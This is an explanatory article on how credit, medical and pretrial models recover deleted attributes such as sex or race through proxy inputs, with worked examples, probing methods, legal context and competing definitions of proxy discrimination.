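# How models recover attributes removed from their inputs, and whether interpretability can detect it

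## What does it mean for a model to use an attribute it was never given?

A lender building a model to predict who will repay a loan will often delete each applicant's sex from the data so that sex cannot affect who gets credit. The lender keeps other facts, such as credit limit, repayment history and age. If men and women differ in those facts, the model may still be able to tell them apart, and its scores may be much the same as if sex had been left in. The same can happen with race, and in models that read X-rays or job applications.

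The lender's case can be tried on a widely used public dataset from Taiwan, which covers 30,000 credit card holders. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) lists 23 features per person, including sex and six months of bills and payments, and a label for whether the person defaulted the next month. Anyone can drop the column for sex, train a model on the rest and examine the results.

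A is the excluded attribute, here sex, which the developer leaves out because it should not affect the decision. X is all the remaining inputs, Y is the outcome the model tries to predict (whether the applicant repays), and S is the score the model computes. The model receives only X, not A, so S = f(X). A proxy for A is an input in X, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about A. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the name on a résumé as an example of a single proxy and a person's browsing history as an example of a combined one.

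### Fairness through unawareness

Fairness through unawareness, or blindness, is the policy of deleting A to prevent discrimination. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) defines a predictor as fair in this sense if it does not explicitly use protected attributes, so any f(X) meets the definition, whatever information X contains.

Removing an attribute is appealing partly because anyone can check compliance by reading the list of inputs. The Stanford course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calls this check the easiest to do and the hardest to defend.

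US anti-discrimination law also encourages deleting A. It recognises two theories of harm, which *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) sets out for lending. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make the decision. Disparate impact means that a neutral procedure produces worse outcomes for one group. Deleting A is the usual way to avoid disparate treatment, and in consumer credit it is close to compulsory. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor "shall not consider" race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). Creditors also may not ask about these attributes, with some exceptions such as mortgage monitoring and self-tests.

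Yet the regulation tolerates a certain amount of leakage. A lender usually may not ask about marital status when someone applies alone for unsecured credit. It may still ask about alimony payments or the ownership of assets, and CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* accepts that the answers may disclose a spouse. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation.)

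The regulation also allowed disparate-impact claims until July 2026, when a final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed this "effects test". Neutral criteria now breach the regulation only if someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a group. The rule also confirms that a statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them, but may not use any other prohibited characteristic. On this reading, a lender that deletes sex and never set out to find a substitute faces little risk of liability under the Act. The courts may read it differently. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a challenge on October 29, 2026, on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair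 Lending Rules* describes it as the second such suit.

Some institutions don't have the attribute in the first place, because European data protection law restricts the collection of racial or ethnic origin or because people decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from unawareness proper, where the omission is a choice. The model receives the same X in both cases, but an institution with no record of A cannot directly audit the model for leakage of A. Lenders in that position usually estimate race instead, often by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses surname and address.

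Computer scientists have long known that deleting an attribute from a model's inputs may not hide it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the example of a social media user whose profile no longer lists their sex or whom they are interested in. These deletions would almost surely not conceal that the user is gay, since months of online activity carry the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls unawareness ineffective for this reason. Training rewards the use of any input that helps to predict Y, so when A is missing, inputs correlated with A tend to get some of the weight A would have had.

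Lenders also delete some proxies for the removed attribute. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners described keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables. But proxies are often good predictors. Length of credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also roughly indicates someone's age, so a lender who drops it to remove a proxy for age loses accuracy.

### Attributes the law does not protect

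The same problem arises when A is not a legally protected characteristic. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its portable scanners mostly serve patients too ill to leave their beds, and those patients have pneumonia more often. The developers leave the scanner type out of the data because it is not itself a sign of disease, but each machine leaves traces in the image, such as its contrast or the patient's position. A model can raise its training accuracy by inferring the scanner type from these traces, but it will then do badly at a hospital that assigns its scanners differently. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of what the model is meant to detect.

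A model can recover a patient's insurer in a similar way. A hospital might remove the insurer from the inputs to a model that ranks patients for follow-up care, but keep each patient's clinic and number of past appointments, both of which may depend on the insurer. The hospital might want to know whether the model has recovered the insurer from these inputs, even if no discrimination law applies.

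### Four findings that people run together

The statement that a model "uses race" can rest on any of four findings, and each needs its own test.

- **Recoverable.** Some model can predict A from X. To test this, a researcher trains a separate classifier on people whose A is on record and checks its predictions on other people. The lender's own model plays no part. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies this way.
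- **Encoded.** Some classifier can predict A from the lender's model's activations, the numbers that the model computes between input and output. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, require prediction better than chance, and point out that the answer depends on the people in the test data as well as on the model.
- **Used.** Changing the model's internal information about A, with the rest held fixed, would change the decision. The test is an intervention: edit the activations, recompute S and see whether it moves. (Rival definitions turn on intent, or on why the proxy predicts the outcome.)
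- **Group gap.** Outcomes, error rates or accuracy differ between groups, whatever the cause. Here the researcher needs only the model's outputs, A and, for error rates, Y.

A hypothetical lender records only each applicant's number of late payments and which of two clothing chains issued their first store card. One chain sells only to women and the other only to men, so a model can infer the applicant's sex exactly from the store card.

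Suppose the lender's model gives the chain zero weight at the first step and carries forward only the count of late payments. If men and women pay late equally often, nothing inside the model distinguishes them, so the model doesn't encode sex even though sex can be recovered from its inputs.

A second model carries both numbers forward, but its final formula multiplies the number for the chain by zero. A classifier that reads the model's internal numbers can identify every applicant's sex, yet changing the number for the chain doesn't change any score, so the model encodes sex without using it. Real networks can easily carry unused information like this, particularly if their developers first trained them for some other purpose.

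In a third model the score starts at 700, loses 10 points for each late payment and loses another 10 if the card came from the women's chain. Half the men have one late payment and half have three, while half the women have none and half have two. Half of each group then scores 690 and half scores 670. Assume also that women and men with the same score repay equally often. Approval rates and error rates will then match at any cut-off, so comparing outcomes would not reveal that the model uses sex. Switching the internal number for the chain would reveal it, because every woman's score would rise by 10 points.

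The reverse also happens. Without the 10-point penalty, women average 690 and men 680, only because women have fewer late payments. Error rates can differ between the groups even when A cannot be recovered from the inputs. If men and women had identical records but women with a given record repaid more often, a single cut-off would turn down more women than men who would have repaid.

A model computes its activations from X alone, so any attribute a classifier can predict from those activations can also be recovered from X. A model also cannot use an attribute that it does not encode. A convincing demonstration that a model uses an attribute therefore also shows that the model encodes it and that it is recoverable from X. The reverse inference is not safe, and most of the confusion comes from concluding that a model uses an attribute because it can be recovered.

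### AUROC

Researchers usually report how well a classifier predicts A as an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that each of five applicants is a woman, and gives the three women 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the two men 0.7 and 0.3. The woman scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a woman and a man, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and ranking every woman above every man would give 1.

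Accuracy can be misleading when groups differ in size. In a pool that is 90% men, a classifier that outputs "man" for everyone is right 90% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC can also understate how much an input reveals about some people, because it averages over everyone. Sharma describes an input that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If 5% of women have a 1 and no men do, the input's AUROC is 0.525, barely better than chance. But the input identifies those 5% as women with certainty, and a flexible model could treat them differently because of it.

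### Activations and linear probes

A neural network turns an input into a score in stages, called layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights. The outputs of the intermediate layers are called activations. For a chest X-ray, the input might be the brightness of 50,000 pixels, and the last layer before the score might hold about a thousand numbers. These numbers summarise the image, and researchers call them its embedding. Most of them have no meaning a person could name, so researchers cannot simply look for the number that stands for sex.

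A linear probe tests whether A can be read from a model's activations even though A was not an input. The researcher runs the trained model, without changing its weights, on people whose A is on record and saves the activations. The researcher then trains a simple classifier on the activations from some of those people. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that A takes a given value. Its AUROC on the remaining people measures how well such a weighted sum predicts A.

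A linear probe can fail to recover information that is present. In the third toy model, men always have an odd number of late payments and women an even number. A linear probe on that count alone can only use the rule that more late payments suggest a man, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, while a classifier that can separate odd from even reaches 1. Parikh and colleagues guard against this by training several kinds of probe, including decision trees and small neural networks.

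A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. Parikh and colleagues argue that some encoding of A is necessary whenever groups differ in Y. Suppose 20% of men and 10% of women default. A perfect model's score, which equals the true outcome, would then predict sex with an AUROC of 0.55, even though it contains only information about default. A probe AUROC slightly above 0.5 may therefore reflect only the difference in default rates. A much higher one means the activations carry more information about A than Y alone accounts for, but doesn't show whether the score depends on that information.

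### What a race label records

All these tests compare a prediction with a label. In most of the medical studies, the race label is self-reported, meaning the patient chose a category from a list. Race in this sense is a social category. The categories vary between countries and change over time, and Wang and colleagues note that people within a single category can look very different. A model that "predicts race" from an X-ray is predicting which category a person chose, and its success does not show that the categories are biological kinds.

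Credit data often lacks self-reported race. When a lender asks about race for a self-test and the applicant does not answer, Regulation B provides for recording it from visual observation or surname. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race from surname and address without asking the applicant. A model that matches BISG labels well may therefore have recovered little beyond surname and address, so a high AUROC against those labels is weaker evidence that it recovered race than the same AUROC against self-reports.

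## Why does a prediction keep the effect of a deleted attribute?

The most accurate score a model can give someone is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. If those people come from two groups with different risks, their average depends on the share from each group. An accurate model's scores can therefore reflect group membership even when it isn't one of the inputs.

### The identity

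Suppose a lender fits a model by minimising the squared difference between scores and outcomes Y. The model can't distinguish applicants with the same inputs x, so they all get the same score s. Their average squared error is the variance of their outcomes plus (E[Y | X = x] − s)², where E[Y | X = x] is their average outcome. The variance doesn't depend on s, so the error is smallest when s equals that average. If Y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, the average is their default rate.

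Applicants with the same X may still differ in A. Their overall average is the average for each value of A, weighted by the share of them who have that value:

E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(A = a | X) × E[Y | X, A = a]

The weights P(A = a | X) are the probabilities that an ideal classifier trained to recover A from X would output. They affect the score even if nobody trains such a classifier or has recorded A. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, apply the identity to insurance, where Y is the cost of a customer's claims. They conclude that a price that merely omits a protected attribute still reflects an implicit inference of it.

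The identity describes the values of the scores, not how a model computes them. A lookup table with one default rate per neighbourhood satisfies it without estimating A. The identity holds exactly only for a perfect fit, which real models approximate. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, expect proxy discrimination to grow as AI improves and datasets get bigger. A possible reason, given the identity, is that a better fit brings scores closer to E[Y | X], and extra inputs usually make A easier to infer.

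### A worked example

Half of a lender's applicants have A = 1 and half have A = 0. Default risk is 0.10 + 0.10A, so it is 20% for applicants with A = 1 and 10% for those with A = 0. The lender deletes A and keeps only a neighbourhood code X, which equals 1 for 80% of people with A = 1 and for 20% of people with A = 0. Neighbourhood itself has no effect on default.

Among applicants with X = 1, 80% have A = 1, so their default rate is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. Among those with X = 0 it is 0.12. A well-fitted model will output these two scores.

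| Applicant | Share of all applicants | True risk | Score without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, X = 1 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A = 1, X = 0 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| A = 0, X = 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| A = 0, X = 0 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The mean score is 0.168 for people with A = 1 and 0.132 for people with A = 0. This gap of 0.036 is 36% of the 0.10 gap that a model with access to A would show. The share is (0.8 − 0.2)² because the imperfect link between neighbourhood and A reduces the gap twice. It first reduces the difference between the two neighbourhoods' scores from 0.10 to 0.06. Then, since each group lives partly in both neighbourhoods, it reduces the gap between the groups from 0.06 to 0.036.

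A person with A = 0 and X = 1 gets a score of 0.18, although their risk is 0.10, only because most of their neighbours have A = 1. If the lender rejects everyone who scores above 0.15, it turns down 80% of the people with A = 1 and 20% of the people with A = 0. With A in the model, it would have turned down everyone with A = 1 and no one with A = 0. Deleting A has therefore changed who gets credit, but it hasn't made the decision independent of A.

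### The linear version

Economists know the same effect as omitted-variable bias. Suppose Y = α + βX + γA plus an error unrelated to X and A. Here β is the difference X makes among people with the same A, and γ is the difference A makes among people with the same X. The best linear prediction of A from X has slope Cov(X, A)/Var(X). When the lender drops A, that prediction takes its place, and the slope on X becomes

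β + γ × Cov(X, A)/Var(X)

In the neighbourhood example, β is 0, γ is 0.10, the covariance is 0.15 and the variance is 0.25. The slope is therefore 0.06, the difference between 0.18 and 0.12.

Most proxies also have some predictive value of their own. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) construct an example in which a model predicts who will miss a court date among 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Of the Black defendants, 80% have a criminal record, compared with 30% of the white defendants. A regression that includes race adds 54.1 percentage points of predicted risk for a record and 33.0 for being Black. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points. The extra 16.6 points are the proxy effect, and they also raise the predicted risk of white defendants with a record. This increase follows from the arithmetic of the two regressions, so it occurs whether or not a record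 or race causes anyone to miss court.

Yang and Dobbie also looked for the effect in 264,379 New York City cases of Black and white men released before trial from 2008 to 2013. Their inputs resembled those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool that excludes race. With race in the model, Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than otherwise similar white defendants. Deleting race changed the other weights a little. For instance, a drunk-driving charge then lowered predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. Of the white defendants, 12% had such a charge, compared with 4% of the Black defendants, so in the model without race the charge served partly as a sign that the defendant was white.

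### How weak proxies combine

Suppose we replace the lender's neighbourhood code with an input that equals 1 for 60% of people with A = 1 and 40% of people with A = 0. This input predicts A with an AUROC of 0.60, and (0.6 − 0.4)², or 4%, of the gap remains in the prediction. A lender that screens inputs one at a time might well keep this one.

The lender might instead have ten such inputs, independent of one another within each group. Each input that equals 1 multiplies the odds that A = 1 by 1.5, and each input that equals 0 divides them by 1.5. Someone with eight ones and two zeros has odds of about 11 to 1, or a 92% chance, of having A = 1 and gets a score of 0.192. Across the whole population, the ten inputs together predict A with an AUROC of about 0.81, and about 30% of the gap remains.

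The single neighbourhood code had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.80, but preserved 36% of the gap. AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks people. When A shifts risk by a constant amount and the inputs have no effect of their own, the preserved share of the gap is the variance of P(A = 1 | X) divided by the variance of A, so it depends on how much the probabilities differ from their average. Even in this simple example, the AUROC alone doesn't determine the size of the effect on scores.

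Real inputs are seldom independent within groups. House prices and postcodes, for example, carry much of the same information, so adding the second reveals less about the deleted attribute than adding the first. But a lender may hold hundreds of inputs rather than ten, and *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) identifies high-dimensional models as the most prone to inferring deleted attributes from the remaining inputs.

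### When deletion works

Deletion removes the effect of A completely if A adds no information about Y once X is known. E[Y | X, A = a] is then the same for every a, so the weights don't matter. This can happen when the inputs include the reason the groups differ. If people with A = 1 default more only because their incomes are less stable, and the lender measures income stability well, no effect of A is left for the prediction to keep. So more data doesn't always make the problem worse.

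Deletion also works if X is unrelated to A. Everyone then has the same P(A = a | X), so the model can't infer A from X. In the linear formula, the two conditions correspond to γ = 0 and Cov(X, A) = 0. Yang and Dobbie think the second condition is nearly impossible to meet for race in American criminal justice, and every input they tested in New York was correlated with race.

A group gap can remain even when A adds no information about risk beyond X. In a variant of the worked example, risk depends only on the neighbourhood, perhaps because one neighbourhood lost its main employer. Risk is 0.20 where X = 1 and 0.10 where X = 0, regardless of A. The model outputs exactly these risks, so its mean predictions for the two groups are 0.18 and 0.12. The gap of 0.06 is larger than the 0.036 in the original example, but none of it comes from inferring A. Comparing the two models by their group gaps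 would therefore wrongly suggest that this one relies more on inferring A.

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm and colleagues) gives an insurance example. A customer's expected claims depend only on one permitted input, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. A second permitted input, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute, affects how variable the claims are but not their average. The obvious price equals the first input, and the protected attribute has no influence on claims once both inputs are known. Yet the price fails three standard tests of group fairness, including the one that requires prices to be statistically independent of the attribute. To pass that test, this insurer would have to charge everyone the same, while a competitor whose customers showed no correlation between the first input and the attribute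 could still use that input to set prices.

Forcing the gap to zero may even require more inference of A. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that can't see A when it makes a prediction but must produce the same distribution of scores in both groups. Building on a result by Divol and Gaucher, the paper explains that the most accurate such model implicitly infers A, because it needs the group probabilities to decide whose scores to adjust.

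### A simulation in which deletion did best

*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) reported a case where deleting gender and race beat more elaborate methods. The study generated synthetic loan applicants with a gender, a race (Group A or Group B) and six other features, such as income, credit score and zip code, and built historical bias into the recorded repayments. The baseline was a logistic regression on all the features. One alternative dropped gender and race. Others set separate approval cut-offs for each group to equalise approval rates, either overall or among people who would repay.

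Every model lost money under the default assumptions. The model without gender and race lost the least, $154,000, compared with $180,000 for the baseline and at least $365,000 for the models with group-specific cut-offs. It also reduced the gap in approval rates from 7.4 to 1.3 percentage points for gender and from 8.2 to 5.7 for race.

Bansal concludes that deletion outperformed the explicit interventions on both fairness and profit. The fairness claim needs qualifying, because equalising approval rates for one attribute shrank that attribute's gap more than deletion did, to 0.6 points for gender and 0.4 for race. However, it widened the gap for the other attribute, whereas deletion narrowed both. Part of the financial advantage came from lending less, since every model lost money on each dollar lent. The reported losses and rates of return imply about $1.8 million in loans for the model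 without gender and race, and $2.5 million to $3.0 million for those with group-specific cut-offs.

Bansal suggests that the synthetic features may be less correlated with gender and race than real features are. The study didn't test this, but it fits the identity, because with weak correlations P(A = a | X) stays close to the population share and little of A's effect carries over. The explanation seems most convincing for gender, where only about 18% of the baseline gap remained, compared with about 70% for race. The features may have been better proxies for race, or the two racial groups may just have differed more in credit score and income, which contributed most to the race gap. Deletion probably wouldn't work as well for a lender with richer data.

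### Averaging the attribute out

A developer can avoid the proxy effect by including A while fitting the model and removing it afterwards. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this for models that set prices or decide eligibility. The developer first fits E[Y | X, A] to people whose A is on record. To score a new applicant, the developer computes a prediction for each possible value of A, keeping the applicant's own X, and averages these predictions with the same weights for everyone:

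S(X) = Σₐ P(A = a) × E[Y | X, A = a]

The method changes the identity only by replacing P(A = a | X) with the population share, P(A = a). In the neighbourhood example, everyone gets 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the method gives the same result as simply deleting A when A adds nothing to the prediction once X is known.

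After averaging, inputs keep the predictive value they have within groups. In Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical, a criminal record still adds 54.1 points, but no longer the extra 16.6. When the model merely omits race, the average predicted risk is 0.32 for white defendants and 0.67 for Black defendants. Averaging changes these to 0.37 and 0.64. Most of the gap remains because more of the Black defendants have records. If those records partly reflect biased policing, averaging does not correct for that bias. Yang and Dobbie therefore also propose fitting the model to white defendants alone and applying it to everyone, which assumes that records measure white defendants' behaviour more accurately.

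Averaging costs some accuracy. In the neighbourhood example, the model without A misses the true risk by 0.02 for 80% of people and by 0.08 for the other 20%. The averaged score misses it by 0.05 for everyone, which raises the mean squared error from 0.0016 to 0.0025. In New York the cost was tiny. Yang and Dobbie simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, and 8.38% of them missed court under the model without race, against 8.40% after averaging. The Black share of those released was 63.6% with race in the model, 69.5% with race deleted and 70.4% after averaging. Deletion alone achieved most of the change, so the proxy effect in this dataset was real but modest. (The simulation covers only people whom judges had in fact released, since nobody can observe whether the others would have turned up.)

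The method requires separating the effect of A from the effect of X, which can be hard. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection from the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who tried the method with a lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. The lasso kept race in some training samples and dropped it in others. When it drops race, the other inputs keep the proxy effect and averaging removes nothing. Yang and Dobbie propose subtracting from each input the part that race predicts and training on what is left, though they say this needs more work. Cleaning inputs one by one may still leave race recoverable from combinations of them. And if X identifies A exactly, as the store card did for the toy lender, no two people in the data share the same X but differ in A, so the two effects can't be separated without further assumptions.

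A developer also needs A for at least some people. Lindholm and colleagues reduce this need with a multi-task neural network that takes only X as input and outputs one price for each value of A, which the insurer then averages. During training the network also predicts A for customers who never disclosed it, so the insurer infers A explicitly in order to remove the implicit inference from the price. In tests on synthetic data, the network did much better than a model trained only on customers with complete records.

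### Is averaging legal?

US law makes the method risky. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) notes that legal scholars have worried that algorithms will largely escape disparate-treatment claims. A developer who includes race when fitting a model gives up some of the protection that comes from deleting it. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) warns of "a tremendous risk of liability" for including a protected attribute. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that courts have moved towards barring government bodies from using formal numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose, which threatens many technical fairness methods.

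Yang and Dobbie reply that averaging uses race only to estimate the weights, and that nobody's own race affects their score. They compare this to the census, which records race without treating anyone differently because of it. Prince and Schwarcz include such models among their possible remedies, but Yang and Dobbie quote them as conceding that the fitting process "explicitly discriminates" in a real sense. The reply seems statistically strong, since two people who differ only in race always get the same score. A lender would still have to persuade a court that fitting a model with sex does not count as considering sex under Regulation B. In 2020 Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody using either of their methods.

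### What changes with pretrained language models

The argument so far assumes a model trained on the outcome it predicts. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. A bank or employer may then use it to judge applications without ever training it on repayment or job performance. The identity still applies to the text. If passages by or about different groups tend to continue differently, a model can predict the next word better by inferring the group from the earlier words. This is a reason to expect language models to encode attributes such as sex, but not necessarily to use them in a lending decision.

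Suppose a language model scores the applicants in the worked example and sees the name of each person's neighbourhood. Its scores need not match 0.18 and 0.12. If the training text mentions one neighbourhood mostly in crime reports, the model may score its residents much worse than the default rate justifies. The model could also ignore the name, or favour the neighbourhood because of later training meant to prevent discrimination. The conditions under which deletion works no longer give any assurance either, because the text may associate A with unreliability even if A adds nothing about repayment once X is known. Experiments on the model itself are needed to measure the size and direction of the effect.

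Pope and Sydnor's method has no direct equivalent here because nobody has estimated E[Y | X, A] from outcomes. A developer could state each value of A in the prompt and average the answers, but those answers would reflect associations in text and the model's response to an explicit mention of race or sex. If the lender then trains the model on its own repayment records, the scores should move towards E[Y | X], and the proxy effect from the worked example returns, along with whatever associations remain from the text.

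## What should count as using a proxy?

A lender deletes race from its data and scores applicants by ZIP code, and Black applicants get worse scores on average. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether such a lender has used race, mostly because they define the use of a proxy differently.

In a made-up version of the case, half the applicants are Black and half are white. They all live in one of two ZIP codes, with 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants in Eastside and the rest in Westside. White applicants in Westside default 10% of the time. Applicants in Eastside default 4 percentage points more often than applicants of the same race in Westside, because Eastside's main employer has closed. Black applicants default 10 points more often than white applicants in the same ZIP code, because they have less family wealth to fall back on, which the lender doesn't record.

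A well-fitted model that sees only the ZIP code predicts a default rate of 22% for Eastside and 12% for Westside. By the omitted-variable formula, 4 points of this difference come from Eastside itself and 6 from the link between ZIP code and race. The lender turns down everyone from Eastside. It is hard to say whether this counts as using a proxy, because ZIP code predicts default partly on its own and partly through race.

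### Association and influence

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for a component of the model whose value is associated with A and whose value, if changed, can change the model's output.

To find components, they write the model as a program and split it in two. One part computes an intermediate value, and the other uses it, along with the original inputs, to reach the decision. For our lender, the intermediate value is whether the applicant lives in Eastside, and the rest of the program refuses applicants who live there and approves everyone else. An algorithm tries every expression in the program as the intermediate value.

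The association between a component P and the attribute A is

1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(A | P) is the uncertainty that remains about A once we know P. The result is 0 if P and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For the lender, it is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72, or about 0.16.

Suppose two applicants are picked at random, and the first is given the second's value of P but keeps their own other inputs. Influence is the probability that this changes the decision about the first applicant. Half the applicants live in each ZIP code, so influence in the lender's model is 0.5. An auditor sets a minimum for each of the two quantities, and the model has proxy use if any component reaches both minimums.

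The association has to run in both directions, from P to A and from A to P. Suppose a bank lends in one mostly white ZIP code and one mostly Black one, and refuses applicants from another mostly white ZIP code and another mostly Black one. Anyone could infer race from the full ZIP code, but the bank's test for approval is unrelated to race, so Datta and colleagues find no proxy use. They do find proxy use in a bank that favours white ZIP codes but hides this by also approving people who showed little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Race and approval are then uncorrelated, so an auditor who saw only the outcomes would miss the proxy use.

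Catching that bank requires access to the program itself. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's input-output behaviour can satisfy four properties they consider natural, such as finding no proxy use when the inputs are independent of A. Their definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts. Their implementation can miss a proxy made of many weak pieces scattered through the program, and they leave deep learning to future work.

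Neither quantity involves the outcome Y. The lender would get the same two numbers if all 10 points came from the closed employer and none from race. Datta and colleagues accept this and leave people to judge whether a given proxy use is acceptable. For example, they trained a model on 125 Japanese credit applications without gender. Its first test, for joblessness, was more associated with gender than its decisions were, but they thought a lender might be able to justify that test.

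Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to models that add up weighted inputs. A component is any sum α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, where the βs are the model's weights and each α lies between 0 and 1. The αs allow for fractions of a term, since part of one term plus all of another may track race more closely than either does alone. The two quantities become

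Association = Cov(P, A)² / (Var(P) × Var(A))

Influence = Var(P) / Var(S)

The lender's ZIP code term has an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting the threshold for either much above 0.05, so the lender's model clearly uses a proxy.

This version can find proxies that nobody would notice by checking inputs one at a time. Yeom and colleagues trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 variables, after removing those that measured race directly. The variable most associated with race had an association of 0.73, but a component built from 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34.

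They also let an auditor exempt one input whose use seems justified. The auditor then excuses a proxy if removing that input from it would stop it from being a proxy, and if it isn't much more associated with race than the input alone. If an auditor exempts ZIP code because of the closed employer, our lender passes. But the exemption also excuses the 6 points that come from race, so it doesn't really solve the problem of mixed predictors.

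### Changing the ZIP code and its consequences

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A proxy is a variable that A affects, directly or through other variables, and that we choose to label as a proxy. A model has no proxy discrimination if the distribution of its scores stays the same whatever value we assign to the proxy:

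P(S | do(P = p)) = P(S | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

The "do" means we set the applicant's ZIP code ourselves, regardless of what would normally determine it, and let the effects follow. Moving our applicants from Westside to Eastside raises their predicted default rate from 12% to 22%, so the lender fails the test.

Datta and colleagues' measure of influence, by contrast, holds the other inputs fixed. Suppose another lender ignores ZIP codes but counts monthly bills, and living in Eastside adds $50 a month to car insurance. If the model adds a point of risk for every $50 of bills, moving someone to Eastside still raises their score. To pass a test that counts this indirect effect, the lender could put ZIP code back into the model and subtract one point for living in Eastside. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that deleting the proxy is enough if it has no effect on the remaining features.

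The verdict depends heavily on the graph and the labels. If race and ZIP code were correlated only because both depended on some third factor, ZIP code would not count as a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe "resolving" variables, which A affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is the choice of department at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone thinking of the closed employer might call ZIP code resolving, while someone thinking of housing segregation might call it a proxy, and the mathematics can't settle which of them is right.

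### Why the proxy is useful

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, count the use of a feature as proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the feature's usefulness to the decision-maker comes "at least in part" from that fact. In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Members are more likely to carry the variants, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. It probably isn't a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more as a result, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race.

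They argue that when the law removes a predictive trait, training will almost inevitably find such proxies, because it searches for correlations without starting from a human causal theory. Deleting the obvious substitutes only shifts weight to less obvious ones. The exception is when a permitted input more directly captures the information the trait provides. If our lender recorded family wealth, the 6 points would disappear and only the 4 would remain.

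Their definition is less clear about the lender as it stands. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, reads the definition as covering only features that would stop predicting the outcome once the model controlled for race. ZIP code would still make a difference of 4 points, so on this reading it isn't a proxy. But the words "at least in part" suggest that the 6 points are enough to make it one.

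*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks the competing definitions into elements that can occur separately. A feature may be able to predict A, the model may use the feature, and the decisions may be associated with A. The feature's ability to predict A may also be the reason the model uses it, which is the element Prince and Schwarcz care about. Tschantz shows why this reason matters with a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The test result is associated with race and affects a prediction of sickle cell anaemia, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when it bears so directly on the disease.

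We can check the reason by comparing the weights with and without race, as Yang and Dobbie did for criminal records. For our lender, the weight on ZIP code falls from 10 points to 4 when race is available, so the comparison separates the two parts of the score. But the comparison isn't always reliable. Ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights, splits the weight equally between two identical inputs. Leaving out either one roughly doubles the weight on the other, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

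### When should a proxy be treated like race?

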